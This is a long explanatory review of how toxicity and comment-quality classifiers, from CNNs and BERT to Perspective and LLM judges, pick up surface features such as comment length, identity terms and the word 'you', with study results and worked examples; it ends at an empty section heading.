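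Conneau and colleagues' CNN differs from the one that Kolhatkar and colleagues used. It has eight convolution layers instead of one, and it receives each word's position, which makes length easier to recover. When Conneau and colleagues trained their CNN to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the probe's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 73.8%. They suggest that models lose information about length as they learn deeper properties of language. This is less likely in a comment-quality classifier, because length helps to predict the labels.

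The comparison by Kolhatkar and colleagues can't settle the question either. It used one training set, and the CNN's and BERT's gaps in error length differed by two words, which is weak evidence of a real difference when there are so few errors. The evidence that the CNN depended less on length than the biLSTM is stronger, and those two networks started from the same word vectors.

However, the CNN did worse than the biLSTM on comments from another site. After training on NYT Picks and Yahoo comments, it had an F1 of 0.72 on Globe and Mail comments, compared with 0.80 for the biLSTM and 0.76 for length alone. This doesn't show that the CNN relied on length, since noisy labels or differences in vocabulary could also explain the low score. A better test would be to train the same network several times with each type of pooling, then compare how much lengthening a comment changes the scores.

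### The same transformer with different training data

Kolhatkar and colleagues also list transformers among the designs that are robust to length. In *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2022) found that this robustness depends on the training data. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on Amazon reviews, using only negative reviews longer than 92 tokens and positive reviews shorter than that. It classified every test review correctly when the test set had the same length pattern, but none when the pattern was reversed. When trained on the full set of reviews, RoBERTa scored 95.1% and 94.1% on the same two tests.

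Smaller differences in length also affected accuracy. When the length distributions of the two classes overlapped by 80%, accuracy was 97% on the matching pattern and 77% on the opposite one. With a 50% overlap, the figures were 98% and 38%. Three other transformers also failed almost completely on the opposite pattern when the classes didn't overlap in length. All these figures come from single training runs on reviews the researchers had selected by length, so they show that a classifier can depend on length but don't measure how strongly a typical comment classifier does.

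Baillargeon and Lamontagne also trained one part of RoBERTa at a time. Training only the final classification part gave 98% on the matching pattern and 51% on the opposite one, so RoBERTa's output must have contained usable information about length before they trained it for this task. Training only the attention layers gave 100% and 0%. Training only the first layer, which represents the tokens and their positions, gave 54% and 55%, so that layer learned to use neither length nor content. It may still supply information about position that later layers turn into a measure of length.

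### Length in text embeddings

Many newer systems use a transformer to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole text. A developer can then train a small classifier on the embeddings. *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in Transformer-based Models (2024)* found that the embeddings of longer texts cluster in a narrow region, and attributed this to attention, which reduces the differences between texts more when the texts are longer.

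In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 long Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. They compared the embeddings of different comments by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Between 10 and 150 words, the average similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968 for the DeBERTa model and from 0.452 to 0.612 for BGE. For a third model, mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend.

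For DeBERTa and BGE, longer comments were also closer to the average of all comments. This closeness correlated with the logarithm of length at 0.52 for DeBERTa and 0.60 for BGE, so a classifier could estimate length from that one direction. The effect was large enough to distort the results of an earlier study by Liu, which had found that conservatives' comments, but not liberals', became more alike after late 2022. Replacing each comment with a random one of similar length reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups.

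Cutting a comment to ten words also removes content, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from that of content. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, argue that content is the main cause. In their experiment with scientific texts, repeating each sentence ten times moved the embeddings only slightly closer together. Joining each sentence to nine random ones had about three times the effect.

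Their explanation is that an embedding works roughly like an average of its sentences, which moves away from each of them as they become more varied. If the distance between two embeddings is 1 minus their cosine similarity, and *C* is the average distance between pairs of *k* sentences, the average distance from a sentence to the whole text is

$$1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{k-1}{k}\,C}$$

For a reason followed by one unrelated sentence, *C* is 1 and the distance is 0.29. With nine sentences that are unrelated to the reason and to each other, the distance is 0.68. If the nine sentences only repeat the reason, the distance is 0. Real models don't average their sentences exactly, but the formula helps explain why a classifier can pass a test with repeated text and still respond to varied filler. The filler could also lower the score, because it dilutes the reason.

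The position of the filler also matters. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (Lee, Goel and Ramchandran, 2024) found that inserting irrelevant text or removing text at the start of a document reduced its similarity to the original by up to 12.3% more than doing so at the end. An auditor should therefore test padding at both the start and the end.

*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization (2025)* reports evidence against a strong effect of length. Across 4,410 texts, the correlations between relative length and each of an embedding's 368 numbers were centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The paper concludes that none of these numbers is likely to distort similarity scores much. But a classifier can combine numbers that are each only weakly correlated with length. Twenty-five numbers that each have a correlation of 0.2 with length,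 and are uncorrelated with each other, would together determine length completely.

We therefore can't infer much about a current classifier's length dependence from the fact that it uses a transformer. DeBERTa, BGE and mpnet are all transformers, but their embeddings responded differently to the same cuts. Mpnet's average similarity stayed stable, but its embeddings may still contain information about length that a probe might find. Language models that write out a verdict don't need a separate pooling step, but they can also pick up a comment's length because they use attention over the whole comment.

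## Which surface features do toxicity models rely on?

Length is related to toxicity in the opposite way to constructiveness. Dixon and colleagues found that toxic comments on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, tend to be shorter than other comments. A toxicity model that relies on length will therefore flag short harmless comments and miss long toxic ones. On a site that also ranks comments by constructiveness, making an insult longer could both lower its toxicity score and raise its ranking.

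Toxicity models also respond to particular words and to how people spell them. The effect of these features can depend on the comment's length. For example, a word may be a sign of toxicity in short comments but not in long ones.

### Identity terms and length

The network that gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score was trained on 127,820 talk-page comments that raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. For "homosexual", the figures were 0.8% and 0.2%. Other identity terms were hardly overrepresented. For example, "black" appeared in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% of all comments.

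In the test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set had the same share, about 370 of its toxic comments and 270 of its non-toxic ones contained "gay". Comments with the word would then have been toxic about 58% of the time, six times the overall rate, and the network would have had few harmless uses to learn from.

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles containing the overrepresented terms. They assumed that encyclopaedia text is non-toxic, so they didn't need to have it all rated, and a check of 1,000 texts found that 99.5% were non-toxic. Based on the rounded figures above, "gay" alone needed about 3,200 passages, roughly two thirds of the total, to bring its share of toxic examples down to the usual level.

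They also sorted the texts into length buckets and balanced each term within every bucket. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that half of all comments are short, and that 15% of the short ones and 5% of the long ones are toxic. A term appears in 100 comments of each length, and 60 of those short comments and 20 of the long ones are toxic. Adding 600 harmless passages brings the term's overall share down to the usual 10%, however long the passages are:

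| | Short texts that are toxic | Long texts that are toxic | All texts that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the term, before | 60 of 100 (60%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40% |
| With the term, after adding 600 long passages | 60 of 100 (60%) | 20 of 700 (3%) | 10% |
| With the term, after adding 300 short and 300 long passages | 60 of 400 (15%) | 20 of 400 (5%) | 10% |
| Whole dataset | 15% | 5% | 10% |

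In the second row the term looks balanced, but a short comment that contains it is still toxic 60% of the time. A network that can detect length could learn to treat the term as a sign of toxicity only in short texts, such as "I am a gay man". A developer who added encyclopaedia passages to balance the term, but ignored length, could easily create this problem, because those passages are probably longer than most insults. Balancing within length buckets, as in the third row, removes the term's extra effect at each length, but length itself still has an effect because short texts remain three times as likely to be toxic.

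### What the balancing achieved

Extra training data can improve a model whatever it contains, so Dixon and colleagues also trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages from Wikipedia articles. They trained the original, control and balanced models ten times each and tested them on 31,866 real comments and 77,000 artificial sentences. They made the artificial sentences, half of which were toxic, by inserting identity terms into templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]". Every term went into the same templates, so a difference in scores between two terms could only come from the terms themselves.

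| Training data | AUC, real comments | AUC, template sentences | Equality difference, false positives | Equality difference, false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.13 | 36.73 |
| With random passages | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.72 | 36.91 |
| With balanced passages | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.94 | 30.73 |

On the template sentences, the share of pairs in which a harmless sentence scored above a toxic one fell from 4.8% to 4.0%. The loss on real comments was negligible. The equality difference, which adds up the differences in error rates between the terms, fell by 29% for false positives and 16% for false negatives. The control model did slightly worse than the original on all four measures, so the improvement came from the choice of passages.

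Most of the unevenness remained, though, possibly because the added passages were both harmless and encyclopaedic in style. The network could have learned that "gay" is harmless in that kind of prose, much as a model trained on New York Times Picks and Yahoo comments can learn to tell the two readerships apart. But the templates sound more like people talking, so at least part of the benefit carried over to ordinary language.

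We also can't tell from the experiment how much the length buckets contributed. Dixon and colleagues write that balancing by length was "especially important", but they report no model balanced without regard to length. The templates they print as examples have 3 to 14 words, which gives little indication of how the model treats identity terms in long comments.

Whether such a bias harms commenters depends on how a site uses the scores. If the site removes high-scoring comments, people will find it harder to discuss being gay. But Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments with the word "gay" may appear sooner than others. A model that scores short comments too high would affect people who write briefly in the same two ways.

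### Other ways of treating identity terms

Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, used Civil Comments, an archive of about 1.8 million comments from a former commenting platform. Raters labeled as toxic 14.9% of the comments that mentioned an identity and 6.8% of those that didn't. Models trained on this data flagged harmless comments two to three times as often when the comments mentioned an identity.

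To break the link, the researchers built a new training set with 50,000 comments from each combination of toxic or non-toxic and identity or no identity. They describe no control for length. The false positive rates of their linear classifier rose from 3% to 10% for comments that mentioned an identity and from 1% to 6% for the others. The ratio between the two rates shrank, but the gap widened from 2 to 4 percentage points. Both rates probably rose because half of the new training set was toxic, compared with about 8% of the original data, which led the model to predict toxicity more often. Dixon and colleagues largely avoided this side effect because they added a small number of harmless texts and left the rest of the data unchanged.

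In *Utilizing Subjectivity Level to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxic Comments Classification*, Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2022) argue that making a model ignore identity terms altogether removes information that can be essential for recognising an attack on a group. They reasoned that such attacks usually express a feeling or opinion, while many harmless mentions are factual, so they gave BERT an estimate of how subjective a comment was, to be used only if the comment contained an identity term. This version did better than ordinary BERT on all four of their datasets, mainly because it produced fewer false positives. But "I love being gay" also expresses a feeling, so subjectivity could become another shortcut.

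### Testing one feature at a time

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) extended the template method to a much wider range of language. It consists of 29 functional tests, which, as in software engineering, give a program a particular kind of input and compare its output with the correct one. Its 3,728 short texts include many close pairs, such as "I hate immigrants" and "I love immigrants". A model that responds mainly to the word "immigrants" will get one of them wrong.

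HateCheck tests for hate speech, which Röttger and colleagues define as abuse aimed at a protected group or at people for belonging to one. Toxicity is broader, so a toxicity model might be right to flag "You make me sick", which HateCheck counts as non-hateful. The results are therefore better evidence of which words and phrases a model responds to than of how well it detects toxicity overall.

Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective's score for identity attacks and two BERT models, each trained on a different collection of tweets. These are the percentages of texts that each model classified correctly:

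| Type of text | Correct label | Perspective | First BERT | Second BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with profanity | hateful | 100.0 | 82.9 | 72.9 |
| Harmless profanity | not hateful | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Hate with a slur | hateful | 66.0 | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group they refer to | not hateful | 28.4 | 39.5 | 33.3 |
| Neutral mention of a group ("I live with two [group]") | not hateful | 84.1 | 20.6 | 58.7 |
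| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | not hateful | 3.8 | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| Objection that quotes hate | not hateful | 15.6 | 26.6 | 32.9 |

Overall, Perspective classified 76.6% of the texts correctly, and the BERT models 63.2% and 60.2%. Both BERT models did worse than a program that labeled every text hateful, which would reach 68.8%. The results for a fourth model, SiftNinja, show why a test needs both hateful and harmless texts. It classified all the harmless profanity correctly, but only because it labeled almost everything harmless, including 98.6% of the hateful texts with profanity.

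**Profanity** was not much of a shortcut for these models. Perspective and both BERT models correctly classified nearly all the harmless profanity and most of the hateful profanity. The test used only Perspective's identity attack score, so the general toxicity score could behave differently.

The results for slurs and negated hate are much worse. Perspective flagged 96% of texts like "No [group] deserves to die", which suggests that the violent phrase affected its scores much more than the "no" did. It also wrongly flagged comments that quoted a hateful statement to object to it. A moderation system with this weakness would remove some of the replies that a site most wants to keep.

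**Dialect** is harder to isolate because it affects vocabulary, spelling and grammar at once. Zhao and colleagues review research on dialect bias, including 2019 work by Sap and colleagues, and report that classifiers flag tweets in African-American English as toxic significantly more often than tweets in standard American English. HateCheck tests a related feature with 19 texts that contain a reclaimed racial slur. Perspective and the second BERT model labelled all 19 hateful, while the first BERT model correctly labelled 17 as not hateful. Both BERT models have the same design, so the difference must come from their training. Reclaimed slurs are only one part of in-group speech, and these texts don't show how much grammar or spelling contributes to the bias.

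A model can also learn the writing habits of a few individuals from its training data. According to a 2019 study that Zhao and colleagues cite, two Twitter users wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets in one dataset. A classifier could do well on that dataset by recognising how those two people write.

**Spelling and spacing** clearly affect detection. Perspective recognised at least 95% of most kinds of openly hateful text, but only 80.1% when a space was missing, as in "Deathto all [group]", and 74.0% when a word had extra spaces, as in "k i l l". Removing a space lowers the word count and adding spaces raises it, yet accuracy fell in both cases, so the likely cause is that Perspective no longer recognised the words, rather than the change in length.

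Much less is known about **capitals and punctuation**. HateCheck has no test for either. Its BERT models were "uncased", meaning they convert all letters to lower case first, so capitals can't change their scores. Researchers could test a model that keeps capitals by scoring the same comment with and without them, then doing the same with exclamation marks. A change in score wouldn't necessarily be an error, because people also use capitals to shout.

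HateCheck can't test whether models rely on length, because its texts average about nine words. A tendency to label short texts as toxic could explain some of the models' errors on harmless texts, but it can't explain most of them, since the same models were almost always right about harmless profanity in similarly short texts. A model that detects a hateful sentence in HateCheck may also miss that sentence in a 200-word comment.

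### How newer models do on these tests

Some language models still wrongly flag comments that quote hate speech to object to it. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three models on HateCheck, using several definitions of hate speech. Llama-3 wrongly flagged 94% of these objections, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%, compared with 84% for Perspective in 2020. Llama-3 and Flan-T5 made fewer mistakes on harmless profanity, with error rates of 6% and 26%.

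More recent models score far higher on HateCheck overall. In September 2026, Wang and Song (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*, 2026) ran it on DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on hateful texts and accuracy on harmless ones, was between 0.953 and 0.966, while Perspective's 2020 results work out to 0.69. The real improvement could be smaller, because HateCheck's texts have been public for years and the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

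Models with high scores can also still depend on identity terms. Wang and Song filled seven different groups into the same 421 sentences and compared the results. Hy4 changed its verdict on 10.5% of the hateful sentences when only the group changed. It missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. One example was "I really can't stand women like you." The first BERT model in the original HateCheck study similarly had 35% accuracy on sentences about women and about 70% on the same sentences about other groups.

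Women's disadvantage remained even when Wang and Song included HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, in the prompt. In 22 of the 30 sentences that Hy4 missed for women, it described the statement as personal dislike or said it didn't target a group, while for at least one other group it cited protected status. Such explanations don't necessarily reflect how a model reached its verdict, but here they match the pattern in the verdicts.

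In the full HateCheck test set, the models seemed to flag harmless texts about some groups more often than others. Most of this difference disappeared when Wang and Song compared otherwise identical sentences about different groups, because HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs for only some of them. Comparisons between short and long comments can mislead in the same way if they also differ in topic.

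Yue also tested the effect of the word "you" by editing comments. One test used replies that were at least two levels deep in a thread and that fewer than 20% of raters had called toxic. Replacing "you" with "they" in these replies lowered Claude Haiku's rate of toxic verdicts from 28.4% to 19.5%. Seven older, dedicated classifiers depended less on the word, since adding "you" to other comments changed their rates by at most 2.7 percentage points.

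Results in English may not carry over to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalent. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) tests language models in Southeast Asian languages. In one set of results, accuracy on implied insults to a group ranged from 38% for DeepSeek to 97% for SeaLLM. High accuracy on hateful texts alone doesn't prove that a model is good, because a model that flags almost everything would also score high.

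### Errors by comment length

*CoGate-LSTM* (Mohammad, 2025) is one of the few papers to break down toxicity results by comment length. It used 159,571 Wikipedia talk-page comments with six labels, including "threat" and "insult". BERT's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the labels, varied only between 0.78 and 0.83 across the length groups. However, the groups add up to nearly the whole dataset, so they seem to include comments that BERT had trained on, which makes the small variation less reassuring.

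F1 also combines both kinds of error, so it can hide a length shortcut just as an overall error rate can. Suppose a test set includes 100 short toxic comments and 100 long ones. A model catches 90 of the short toxic comments and wrongly flags 30 short harmless ones. It catches 75 of the long toxic comments and wrongly flags 8 long harmless ones. Its F1 is 0.82 for both lengths, even though it wrongly flags more short comments and misses more long toxic ones.

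Error totals don't show which features a model relies on. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) counted 118 false positives and 120 false negatives for a model tested on Civil Comments, and concluded that the model had no bias towards flagging too much or too little. But the paper's description of the errors suggests that vocabulary was one cause. The false positives tended to be political or emotional comments with strong words, and the false negatives expressed hostility indirectly.

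Some researchers avoid the problem by excluding the shortest and longest comments. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) left out all comments under 15 or over 300 characters, citing earlier research on the limitations of toxicity models with short and very long texts. At HateCheck's average word length, 300 characters is about 55 words. A news site can't do this, because many of its most constructive comments are longer than that.

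None of these studies reports false positive and false negative rates by comment length, so we don't know how often current toxicity models flag short harmless comments or miss long toxic ones. Yue divided comments into five length bands, but only to check the effect of the word "you". Anyone with access to a classifier could measure these rates by scoring a sample of the Civil Comments archive, which already has toxicity ratings.

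## Do the rankers and language models in use now favour long comments?

Two research teams that ranked comments by Perspective's scores for constructive qualities noticed that the top comments were long. A third team dropped one of those scores because it mostly measured length. None of them compared comments of equal length, so it isn't clear how much of their results comes from length. Perspective closes at the end of 2026. Most of the evidence on length bias in the language models replacing it comes from comparisons of chatbot answers, not comments.

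### Constructive comments at the top of the page

Saltz, Jalan and Acosta, all at Jigsaw, tested whether readers think better of a comment section when its most constructive comments come first (*Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness*, 2024). They used the comments under two New York Times articles: an opinion piece on partisan politics (1,317 comments) and a list of New York's best restaurants (556 comments).

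For each article, the researchers made four pages of ten comments. One page kept the newspaper's own order. The other three showed the ten comments that scored highest for constructiveness, curiosity and personal stories, respectively. The 460 participants, all American news readers, each saw one type of ranking for both articles on a mock-up of a phone screen, then answered questions about the comments.

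The rankings by constructiveness and curiosity both improved readers' opinions of the political comments:

| Average rating of the political comments | Newspaper's order | Ranked by constructiveness | Ranked by curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative (1 to 4) | 2.13 | 2.69 | 2.65 |
| Trustworthy (1 to 4) | 1.89 | 2.35 | 2.33 |
| Interesting (1 to 4) | 2.21 | 2.63 | 2.59 |
| A newcomer would get hostile replies (1 to 5) | 4.53 | 4.14 | 4.16 |

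Ranking by personal stories made no significant difference to the political comments. Comments under the restaurant list seemed significantly more informative when ranked by constructiveness (3.33, compared with 2.98 for the newspaper's order) or by personal stories, but nothing else improved significantly. Ranking by curiosity didn't help there, probably because readers wanted recommendations rather than questions.

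The comments ranked by constructiveness were typically longer than those on the other pages. Some readers found them well thought out, but many complained, and one called them "a little exhausting". Saltz and colleagues didn't control for length or report average lengths.

Length could explain part of the improvement in informativeness, since ten long comments contain more text than ten short ones, but it is a less obvious explanation for the drop in expected hostility. On the political article, the ranking by curiosity achieved almost the same results with shorter comments, so the extra length of the constructive ones doesn't seem to have mattered much. But the curious comments may still have been longer than those in the newspaper's order. A fifth page with the ten longest comments would have provided a length-only baseline.

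Even a weak length dependence can have a large effect on a page like this, because only the highest-scoring comments appear on it. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 10 of 1,317 comments score about 2.8 standard deviations above the average. Suppose that the logarithm of length also follows a bell curve, that one standard deviation corresponds to a doubling of length, and that *r* is the correlation between score and log length. The ratio of a typical top-ten comment's length to an ordinary comment's length is then about

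$$2^{2.8r}$$

When a classifier's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with comment length, its top ten comments are about 1.8 times as long as ordinary ones. At a correlation of 0.6, they are about 3.2 times as long. Even a seemingly weak correlation can therefore fill the top of a page with long comments.

### A page that represents its readers

Ranking by quality might also exclude some viewpoints from the page. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) proposed preventing this with justified representation, a rule from the theory of elections. If 304 people take part and the page has room for eight comments, then whenever 38 people (an eighth of them) all approve of the same comment, the page must include a comment that at least one of those 38 approves of.

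They tested the rule on answers to ten questions about campus protests. About 300 Americans took part in each of two sessions on Remesh, a platform where people write short answers and vote on other people's. For each question, they picked eight comments in three ways: by the number of people who approved, by the lowest approval rate among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants, and by the average of seven Perspective scores, including reasoning, curiosity, nuance and respect.

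| How the eight comments were picked | Participants who approved of none of them | The same, after applying the rule | Questions where the picks already met the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 18% | 5% | 3 of 10 |
| Lowest approval rate among the political groups | 15% | 4% | 5 of 10 |
| Perspective scores | 5% | 2% | 10 of 10 |

Perspective's success surprised Revel and colleagues because its scores depend only on a comment's text, not on who approves of it. They suggest that qualities such as compassion and reasoning may appeal to a wider range of people than a compromise between three political groups does. In one example, they found Perspective's picks "much longer and more substantial" than the others, and they mention length as another possible explanation.

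That explanation depends on how the researchers measured approval. Each participant voted on only a few comments, and Remesh's software predicted how likely they were to agree with the rest. The researchers counted any probability above 0.5 as approval. If the software predicted more agreement with longer comments, Perspective's picks could seem popular only because they were long. The cut-off could exaggerate the effect, because raising a prediction from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a rejection into an approval.

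The ranking by number of approvals counts against this explanation. It used the same predictions, so it should also have favoured long comments, yet its picks for a question about limiting inappropriate protests included the short comment "More of a police presence." Several of its other picks also asked for police, so they probably appealed to the same people. Its eight picks left 12% of participants without a comment they approved of, compared with 1% for Perspective's. Perspective's picks may have done better because they were more varied, or because longer comments make more points that someone can agree with. Comparing the software's predictions with real votes at each comment length would help to show whether it favoured long comments.

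The main finding, that the rule improves representation with little loss in Perspective score, depends less on length. The rule lowered the total score of the eight comments by 6% to 16%, depending on the question. But if the score partly measures length, some of that loss may only mean that the newly selected comments were shorter.

### Six months of re-ranked feeds

The largest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), recruited 9,386 Americans who installed a browser extension that changed what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election and randomly assigned each person to one of five new ranking methods or to a control group that kept the platforms' usual order.

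Two of the methods used Perspective to reorder posts and comments. One moved items up if they scored high on qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The other also moved items down for qualities such as insults and moral outrage. Both methods moved items by an average of about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

Stray and colleagues planned to include Perspective's nuance score but removed it because it "ended up mostly picking up on comment length", which they blame on poor training data. This affects the interpretation of the Remesh experiment, where nuance was one of the seven scores averaged. If both studies used the same version of the classifier, padding a comment could have raised its nuance score, and a rise of 0.7 with the other six scores unchanged would have raised its average by 0.1.

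Removing the worst score doesn't guarantee that the others ignore length, and the researchers don't report testing them. Subtracting negative scores could even strengthen a preference for long comments. The second method roughly followed the formula

$$\text{ranking score} = \text{bridging} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{persuasion} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{toxicity}$$

where "bridging" stands for the positive qualities, and "persuasion" and "toxicity" for two groups of negative ones. Suppose that doubling a comment's length, without changing its quality, raises the bridging score by 0.04 and lowers the toxicity score by 0.04, because toxic comments tended to be short in the training data. The ranking score then rises by 0.06, half as much again as the bridging score alone.

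Across all five methods, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. An index that combined these feelings with how comfortable people were having friends in each party fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The method that moved positive items up and negative items down lowered the index by 0.042. The method that only moved positive items up lowered it by 0.015, too little to rule out chance.

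Longer posts alone seem unlikely to make people feel warmer towards their opponents. But longer posts may also be calmer or better argued, so a method that favours length could still improve what people read. To test this, the researchers would have needed another group whose feeds were ranked by length.

The effects on time spent can also be explained without length. With the method that used both positive and negative scores, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.48 more on X. A method that replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes didn't use Perspective scores but had similar effects, with 0.46 fewer minutes on Facebook and 0.36 more on X.

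### Language models as judges

Another of the five methods used GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model, to rate from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging the average Democrat and the average Republican would find a post. Posts that scored at least 3 for both could replace political posts in people's feeds. Stray and colleagues say they did not systematically validate these ratings, so we don't know whether the ratings favoured long posts.

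Rankers and language models might favour long comments because longer text tends to contain more information, an explanation that comes from research on chatbots. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) studies language models that choose the better of two answers, and attributes their choices to desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. In this account, the judge favours answers with more information, so a chatbot that writes longer answers wins more often even if its answers are no more correct. The proposed remedy is to compare answers of similar length.

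The explanation only partly applies to comments. Relevant information helps make a comment constructive, so a model should reward it. Padding adds no information and so should bring no benefit, but two of the five models in Soumik's padding test clearly preferred padded answers. They may have treated filler as information, or length itself may have affected their choices.

Results from pairs of answers also can't be converted directly into an effect on the scores of single comments, because a small bias can decide every pair but change few scores. Suppose that padding a comment raises a model's estimate of its quality by 0.15, and that the model rounds the estimate to a whole number from 1 to 5. When it compares the two versions side by side, it picks the padded one every time. When it rates them separately, an increase from 3.20 to 3.35 changes nothing, while one from 3.40 to 3.55 turns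 a 3 into a 4. If estimates are spread evenly between whole numbers, only 15% of comments gain a point.

That modest effect can still matter on a comment page. If the site promotes everything rated 4 or higher, padding can lift comments that would otherwise fall just below the cut-off. If it sorts by rating, one extra point can move a comment past hundreds of others, because thousands of comments share the same few grades.

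### A false rise in toxicity

A study of single comments shows how much a model's reliance on a surface feature can damage research. Many researchers use automatic scores to measure, for instance, whether online discussions become more toxic as they go on. Yue tested what happens to such findings when language models replace Perspective or human raters. The study used 1.25 million comments from the Civil Comments archive, arranged in their original threads. A comment that starts a thread has a reply depth of 0, a reply to it has a depth of 1, and so on.

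| Source of the toxicity labels | Change in the share of toxic comments per reply level (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human raters | −0.12 |
| Detoxify, an older toxicity classifier | +0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 5% of the articles | +1.24 |

Toxicity fell by about 0.6 points between the first comment and the fifth level of replies according to the raters, but rose by 4.7 points according to Haiku. That rise is large for an archive where raters called only 7.6% of comments toxic.

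The cause was the word "you", which made Haiku far more likely to flag a harmless comment. People tend to address the person they are replying to, so the word is more common deeper in a thread. Among comments that raters called non-toxic, "you" or a related word appeared in 23% of those that started a thread and 61% of those at least six replies down. Haiku's false positives therefore became more common with depth, even though toxicity did not.

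Yue gives a simple example with invented numbers. Suppose that 10% of comments are toxic at every depth, and that a model catches 80% of them. It also flags 5% of harmless comments at depth 0, and one percentage point more at each further level. At depth *d*, the share of comments it flags is

$$0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times (0.05 + 0.01d) = 0.125 + 0.009d$$

The toxicity rate measured by the model rises by 0.9 percentage points per level, although the true rate is constant. If the model's false positive rate had stayed at 5%, the measured rate would have been 12.5% at every depth, which is too high but correctly shows no trend.

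To confirm that the word "you" itself caused the problem, Yue replaced it with "they" or "them" in all 24,116 comments that contained it in a sample of the archive. This cut the difference between Haiku's trend and the raters' trend by two thirds, from 1.23 points per level to 0.40. In comparisons within the same thread, the difference fell from 0.75 to zero.

### Could the model be right?

Some of the comments that Haiku flagged may have been hostile in ways the raters missed. No rater called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, for example, but many people would call it an insult. Whichever verdict is right, the pronoun changed Haiku's, because Haiku stopped flagging the comment when "you" became "they", although the new sentence is hardly kinder.

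Other evidence also supports the raters. They saw each comment without the one it replied to, so they could have missed some hostility, but a separate group who saw both also found that toxicity fell slightly with depth. Haiku's bias was just as strong in comments where no rater had reported toxicity, an insult or anything similar. Its false positive rate for those comments rose from 8.3% when they contained no second-person words to 42.9% when they contained four or more.

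Several obvious remedies failed. Showing Haiku the comment being replied to increased its difference from the raters' trend among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level. Telling it that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself also increased the difference, as did letting it reason at length before answering. Making it stricter, by having it rate comments from 0 to 100 and flag only as many as the raters had, still left about a third of the difference.

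The same bias doesn't always create a false trend. When asked about hate speech on Reddit, Haiku flagged harmless comments somewhat more often if they contained "you". Its labels still correctly showed hate speech falling with depth, but they understated the fall, at 1.19 points per level instead of 2.52. Whether a bias reverses a finding depends on its strength, on how closely the feature correlates with the variable being compared, and on the model's other errors.

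### Good agreement can hide a wrong result

Researchers usually check an automatic labeller by measuring how closely its labels match people's. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In Yue's tests, the version of Haiku that rated comments from 0 to 100 had a kappa of 0.31, compared with 0.26 for Gemma, an open model from Google. Yet Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising with depth, while Gemma's correctly showed a slight fall. Giving Haiku eight labelled examples raised its kappa from 0.25 to 0.27 but made its false trend worse.

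Kappa can't detect the problem because it combines errors from all depths. Yue proves that a model with a kappa of 0.9 could still produce a trend on this archive anywhere from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. More data doesn't help either, because the errors all shift the trend in the same direction and so don't cancel out. In samples of 10,000 to 100,000 comments, Haiku and the raters led to different conclusions about the trend at least 70% of the time.

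A standard correction for errors made the result worse. It divides the measured trend by recall minus the false positive rate, to undo the weakening effect of random errors. Haiku caught about 65% of toxic comments and flagged about 19% of harmless ones, so the corrected trend is

$$\frac{0.93}{0.65 - 0.19} \approx 2.02$$

The correction assumes that errors are equally common at every depth. When they aren't, it magnifies the false trend along with any real one.

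### The same problem with length

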